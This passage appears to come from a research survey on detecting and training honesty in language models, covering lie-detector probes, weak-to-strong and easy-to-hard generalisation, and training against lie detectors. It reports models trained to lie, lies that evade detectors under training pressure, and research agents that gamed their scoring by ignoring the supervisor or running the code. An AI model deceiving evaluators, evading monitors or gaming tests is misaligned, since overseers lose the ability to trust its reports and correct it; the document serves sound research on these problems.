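Cooney and colleagues first tested detectors on 31 public models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, that were instructed to lie about trivia. They used only questions that a model answered correctly under neutral instructions. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This suggests that the relevant signal becomes easier to find as models improve, which is encouraging for efforts to read honesty from activations.

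Lies were much harder to detect in the 13 trained models. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly accepted. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Lies under instruction | Trained lies | AUROC on trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false facts, which reads the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
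| Probe that reads the model's "yes" or "no" when asked if it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The AUROC figures are less bleak because they don't depend on the cut-off for calling something a lie, which the researchers had set so that only 1 percent of ordinary replies would count as lies. The probes still ranked lies above honest answers more often than chance, but the cut-off no longer fell in the right place. Cut-offs are fragile in general. When the team corrected an apparent mistake in how an earlier, much-cited study had set its cut-off, the share of lies caught fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

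A further experiment tested whether the decline came from fine-tuning or from the type of lie. The researchers used an ordinary Qwen model, with no fine-tuning, and instructed it to assume the user's gender and deny it. The probe trained on facts and the classifier based on unrelated questions still did no better than guessing, so they had not learned a general sign of lying. The probe that uses a question about lying reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning was what had weakened it.

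The fourth detector was another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the whole transcript, including the written reasoning. It reached 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning reveals their beliefs. Most evidence of this kind is somewhat circular, because researchers must detect a model's real belief before they can show that it is lying. They can therefore only build test cases in which at least one detection method works, whereas a real deceiver might evade them all.

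Cooney and colleagues conclude that these detectors may be useful as one tool among several in an audit, but can't support a claim such as "this model is at least 95 percent likely not to believe it has a certain goal". Even better detection of false statements would miss some deception. Berger (*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, 2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with misleading statements that weren't false.

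### A test that would settle the point

A convincing test would fix the whole method in advance, including the layer, the prompt wording, the cut-off and which of the two groups counts as true, because each of these choices can reflect hidden knowledge of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues tried three reasonable prompts on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, and the accuracy of the unsupervised methods changed noticeably from one prompt to another. There was no principled reason to prefer any of the three.

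The method would then have to find truth on a range of tasks where some other feature is stronger and gives different answers. Old software offers good test cases. Reviewers approved the flawed FFmpeg code, for example, so "reviewers think this is safe" was true of it while "this is safe" was false. Researchers could collect many such programs, confirm by other means that the model recognises the flaws, and see which answer the method gives. They would also need to alter the representation the method found and check that the model's behaviour changed accordingly.

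If a method without labels passed such tests on many subjects, the theorem about Alice would still hold but matter much less in practice. If only probes trained with labels passed, the model would represent truth, but consistency would not be enough to identify it. If labelled probes also failed whenever the subject changed, models might have no single representation of truth, and each new subject would need its own labels. The PolitiFact results point towards the more pessimistic answers, since the easy-to-hard probe also followed political leaning there. However, they come from one small model and a probe that had learned only to compare numbers.

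## Does honesty hold on questions nobody can check, and under training pressure?

Researchers can't test a method on the questions people need it for, because nobody knows the answers. Suppose a method gives the right answer for a thousand programs whose security holes are already on record. The owner of a new program still wouldn't know whether the method works on a kind of hole that no reviewer has ever noticed.

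The five views disagree here too. Those who distrust feedback cite Theorem 5.2, which shows that even perfect feedback in training can't guarantee honesty where the evaluator would later make mistakes. Those who favour ordinary training still expect honesty learned on checkable questions to carry over, and researchers who train probes on labelled statements rely on a similar assumption about activations. Debate is meant to avoid this assumption by reducing a hard question to something a person can check. Supporters of consistency try to avoid it by using no labels, but the 2026 stress tests found no such method that worked reliably.

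### A strong model with a weak supervisor

In 2023 nobody could experiment on a model that was better than people at most things, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a substitute. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they put a small model in the place of the human evaluator and a much larger one in the place of the model that people can't check. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned the large model, the "student", on those labels, some of them wrong. To estimate the best the student could have done, they also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels.

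Their measure of success compares the three models:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (best accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 72 percent, and the copy trained on correct labels 90 percent. The student has recovered (72 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 0.4, of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. If it had copied every label, mistakes included, it would have scored 60 percent and recovered none of the gap. A student that does better than its labels is probably drawing on what it learned in pretraining.

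Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes more than 0.4 when the two models were closer in size | Training models of intermediate size in between |
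| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never more than 0.2 | First fine-tuning the student on the replies without their ratings |

The last task is closest to what developers do in RLHF, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

The confidence method made the largest difference. It adds a term to the training loss that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical gap recovered on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The method relies on the student's confident predictions being mostly right, so it would also strengthen a misconception the student held confidently.

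Without that term, students gradually learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every label once. On the language questions, stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15% of the gap, but finding that point requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It bounds the student's error in terms of how good the weak model is, and the bounds support stopping before the student fits the weak labels too closely.

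### Automated research on the same problem

Progress was slow until researchers handed the problem to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a model with half a billion parameters supervise a student with four billion on judging which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results, at a cost of about $18,000, and their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap.

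One of their methods, which recovered 0.93, used contrast-consistent search to decide which of the supervisor's labels to trust. It gave more weight to examples where the search and the label agreed, and used the labels to determine which of the search's two groups was the true one.

The 0.97 overstates what the agents achieved, because they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever scored well. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports a fairer test, on new tasks, where the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on judging maths solutions and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best recovered 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, the gain was only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they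 did not draw out the larger model's preferences well enough, because they asked it only for a single-letter choice.

The agents also cheated. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which worked. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, though they caught and disqualified the entries. They had the correct answers to check against here, but they wouldn't if they were using such agents to improve oversight of questions nobody can answer.

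### Why a weak model is an imperfect stand-in for a person

A person's mistakes may be much easier for a large model to copy than a small model's, because pretraining teaches a model to predict people's misconceptions but not the errors of one particular small model. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models agreed less with the mistakes of their small-model supervisors than smaller students did. This is encouraging if the pattern holds for human supervisors, but it might reverse because larger models are also better at predicting people. In early experiments, students did worse when the researchers added easily imitated errors to the labels.

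The second difference is that the student, GPT-4, had probably read many questions like those in the tests, along with people's correct answers. A model that has worked out something no person knows can't have read it anywhere, and that knowledge may be harder to draw out. In a first attempt to test this, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier to supervise a newer model that had learned from pictures without any labels. The newer model still did considerably better than its supervisor. This suggests the effect doesn't depend entirely on having seen the answers, although recognising objects in pictures is easy for people.

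Both differences make the experimental results look better than they would on the real problem. To check how much they matter, Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models. The children would make human mistakes, and adults would know the right answers.

### Reliable labels for easy questions only

A developer could instead refuse to use unreliable labels, train only on questions that people find easy, and hope for easy-to-hard generalisation. The early results were surprisingly good. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested it on school and college science, trivia and maths word problems. They measured accuracy on hard questions after training on easy ones, after training on hard ones, and with no training:

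supervision gap recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) ÷ (hard-trained − untrained)

Training on easy examples usually recovered 70 to 100 percent of the gap. It recovered less when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. For college science questions, examples from the eighth year of school recovered 74 percent of the gap, while examples from the third year recovered 57 percent. Easy training data could still be the better choice when people mislabelled hard questions twice as often as easy ones, for example 20 percent of the time instead of 10. As few as ten easy examples in the prompt could be enough, so Hase and colleagues think the examples mostly draw out what the model already knows.

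Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less of this effect. They ranked questions from six benchmarks by how thousands of models had done on them, using a formula from educational testing:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(model's ability − question's difficulty))

Researchers sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit disappeared as the levels grew further apart, and in some cases the model ended up less accurate than before training.

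Part of the disagreement is about what "hard" means. In Kordi and colleagues' data, how hard a question was for people was almost unrelated to how hard it was for models, so many of the "hard" questions in the earlier study may have been easy for the model. But difficulty for people is the more relevant measure here, because evaluators run into trouble when people can't check the answer. Owners would want to rely on the model for questions that are hard for people and easy for the model.

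The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods on planning problems and found that training on easier problems improved results on harder ones with every method except ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with GRPO did best.

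Another option is to train an evaluator, rather than the answering model, on easy questions. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on the three easier levels of a set of competition maths problems, then used them to score solutions at all five levels. The reward models also picked out better solutions to the hard problems. Reinforcement learning with these reward models could produce a better problem-solver than rewarding correct final answers on the full set, including the hard problems. The method relies on solutions with steps that a reward model can check, so it would help less with a report that a program has no security holes.

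These experiments all measured accuracy, and none gave the model a reason to answer falsely. A model that learns from easy maths to do hard maths might still give its evaluator false answers when the evaluator can't check them. People had also already written down answers to all the hard questions, and Hase and colleagues warn that some may have been in the models' pretraining text.

### Alice, Bob and the hard questions

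Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested both difficulties together in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". With "Bob" in the prompt, a model trained on addition accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, and a model trained on capitals answers as if the capital were always the largest city in its region. They made 96 such models from eight pretrained ones and twelve sets of questions.

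They trained probes on the activations for Alice's easiest questions, then tested them on Bob's hardest. This resembles the position of a developer who can verify that a model is honest on easy questions and wants the truth about hard ones where its answers are false. A probe that has learned to predict the model's output will match Bob's answers, while one that has found what the model represents as true will still match Alice's.

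On average, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to follow Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained and tested on Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about three quarters of the difference. It recovered 92 percent on questions about whether a review was positive, but only 40 percent on science questions. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 percent when it used only Alice's easy examples and 15 percent when it used all the examples, even though its supposed advantage is that it can learn from unlabelled hard questions.

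Probes on the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose signal on Alice's questions was nearly as strong as the best layer's. A developer could apply that rule without knowing the answers to any of Bob's questions.

Following the Alignment Research Center's work on anomaly detection, they also tried to recognise when a model was producing its answer in an unusual way. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged prompts whose outputs were far from that pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.95. The detector did less well on the sets where the models had barely learned Bob's errors, which suggests that it responded to how the model was answering and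 not only to the different name.

These results are good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, even on questions harder than those the probe was trained on. They are weaker evidence about human simulators, because the researchers trained the models on Alice's answers, which were always right, even on hard questions. A probe that had learned "what Alice would say" would have scored as well as one that had learned the truth. The test would be more demanding if Alice made mistakes on hard questions and the model could recognise those mistakes.

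### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that adds a short description of the evaluator, including its faults, to every training prompt. The model can then learn how its rewards depend on the evaluator, instead of learning a single behavior that suits a flawed one. When the model is used, the developer describes an ideal evaluator, hoping the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

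In their arithmetic experiment, the model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. Each prompt gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage. The more suggestible the evaluator, the more reward the model earned for agreeing with a wrong answer.

| User's answer | Model's reply | Reward at 33% suggestibility | Reward at 100% suggestibility |
|---|---|---|---|
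| Right | "You are correct" | 1 | 1.5 |
| Right | "You are incorrect" | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | "You are correct" | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | "You are incorrect" | 1 | 1 |

Training used levels from 33 to 100 percent, and the test used 0 percent. The trained models approved 21.6 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 percent for models trained without the labels and 47.6 percent for models trained with random ones. The method worked well in six of nine training runs, but in the other three the models kept the original model's habit of agreeing.

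The other experiment fine-tuned a model on slanted answers to political questions. Each prompt labelled the answer's perspective, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. With a new label describing an unbiased evaluator, the model treated opposing requests even-handedly 64.8 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for models trained with no labels or random ones. But the model scored 82.0 percent before this training, so the labels only partly prevented the loss of even-handedness. One Claude model graded the answers and another wrote the training examples, which could have favoured the method.

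An ideal evaluator would know everything the model knows, but no such evaluator takes part in training. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the model might treat a label as a clue to which real evaluator it faces, and ignore a description that matches no real evaluator. They expect the model to take the description at least partly at face value, but they are uncertain. They also argue that developers can describe the faults in feedback more accurately than they can remove them.

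Neither experiment tests that step. An unbiased perspective lies between the progressive and conservative ones the model had already seen. In the arithmetic task, correcting a wrong answer earned more reward than agreeing with it whenever suggestibility was below about 67 percent, so half of the training range rewarded honesty. The ideal evaluators were less biased or less suggestible than the others, but had no extra knowledge. In the program owner's case, the model would have to imagine an evaluator who recognises a hole that no real evaluator has recognised, and then report it.

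### Evidence about questions nobody can check

A convincing test needs questions that the evaluators can't answer but that someone can settle later. These are easier to find than they were in 2023, because models have now discovered security holes that reviewers had missed. Researchers could have ordinary programmers label code, keep any mistakes in the labels, and train a model only on those labels or only on the cases the programmers found easy. The researchers would then check the model's answers on the holes that every programmer had missed.

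The test would also need evidence that the model had recognised those holes, since otherwise a wrong answer might be an honest mistake. If the model reported them across many subjects, and kept doing so as its lead over the evaluators grew, the optimists would have a strong case, but no guarantee. If it gave the programmers' answers even where they were wrong, it would be behaving as an evaluation simulator. No result would cover questions that nobody can answer, but the trend as the gap between model and evaluators widened would show how far it is safe to extrapolate.

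### Training with a lie detector

The third disagreement is about whether a detector stays reliable once its results affect a model's training. If a probe identifies lies well, a developer will want to use it to penalise them, but training could then favour lies that the probe misses. OpenAI's confessions face a similar risk, since training rewards the model when a judge rates its confession as honest.

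Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using about 65,000 examples. Each example gave a model background facts, a question, and both a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the mistake, and the deceptive one denies it.

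The researchers trained a probe as a lie detector on 5 percent of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They assumed that ordinary reviewers prefer a pleasing lie to the truth unless the detector flags it, in which case a more careful reviewer rejects it. They therefore scored an undetected lie at 2 points, the truth at 1, and a detected lie at −1. If the detector catches 70 percent of lies, the average lie scores 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1, or −0.1, well below the 1 point for telling the truth. But a model that learns which lies the detector misses can score close to 2 every time.

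The first of three conditions that favoured honesty is an accurate detector. With GRPO, in which the model tries several answers to each question, a detector that caught 95 percent of lies produced a model that lied in 8 percent of its answers, while one that caught 57 percent produced a model that lied in 93 percent. Lying fell abruptly once the detector caught somewhere around 70 to 75 percent of lies. But catching more lies also meant more false alarms. A detector that caught about 91 percent of lies wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest answers, while one that caught about 68 percent flagged only 0.1 percent. In 100,000 honest answers, the careful reviewers would have about 1,000 false alarms to examine instead of 100.

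Limiting exploration also helped. In a training method called DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of paired answers, so it can't try many different lies and learn which ones earn a reward. With a detector that caught 82 percent of lies, a model trained with DPO lied in 15 percent of its answers. The rate rose gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25 percent at realistic detector accuracy.

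The remaining condition is that the model stays close to an honest starting point. Training can include a penalty for changing too much:

training objective = reward − β × difference from the original model

When the detector caught about 70 percent of lies, a large β brought lying close to zero, but with a small β about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90 percent, β mattered much less. The penalty preserves the original model's behaviour, so it promotes honesty only if that model is honest.

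Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend a detector that catches more than 90 percent of lies on the relevant kind of question, a training method with little exploration, a strong penalty for changing the model, and a separate monitor that plays no part in training. Their original detector was somewhat useful even after training had gone wrong, because many of the lies it missed scored much higher than honest answers. A stricter cut-off would have caught those lies, but with more false alarms.

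A developer may have trouble meeting the first condition where it matters most, because the detector's accuracy has to hold for lies about questions nobody can check, and nobody can count how many of those lies it misses. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors that worked well on lies models were instructed to tell often failed, at the same cut-off, on lies models had learned through training. A developer could measure 95 percent accuracy on familiar lies when the detector's accuracy on other lies is well below 70 percent.

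The experiment also has limits that could make the danger look smaller or larger than it is. It used one dataset, simulated reviewers and models with at most eight billion parameters, and found no clear trend with size. Detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, but larger models may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. Developers of leading reasoning models also tend to use a small β. The detector read each answer through a copy of the original model, so the model in training could evade it only by changing its words. A detector that reads the activations of the model in training might catch more, or training might change those activations until the detector stopped working.

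To settle this, researchers would need to train much larger models against a detector of that last kind, for as long as developers train models for release. They would need to measure honesty using facts and monitors that never influenced a reward, and to include types of lie that the detector was not built on. If honesty held up as training continued, developers could use detectors to train models as well as to monitor them. If the detector flagged fewer lies while the independent checks found as many as before, it would be safer to keep detectors out of training so that their alarms could still be reliable.
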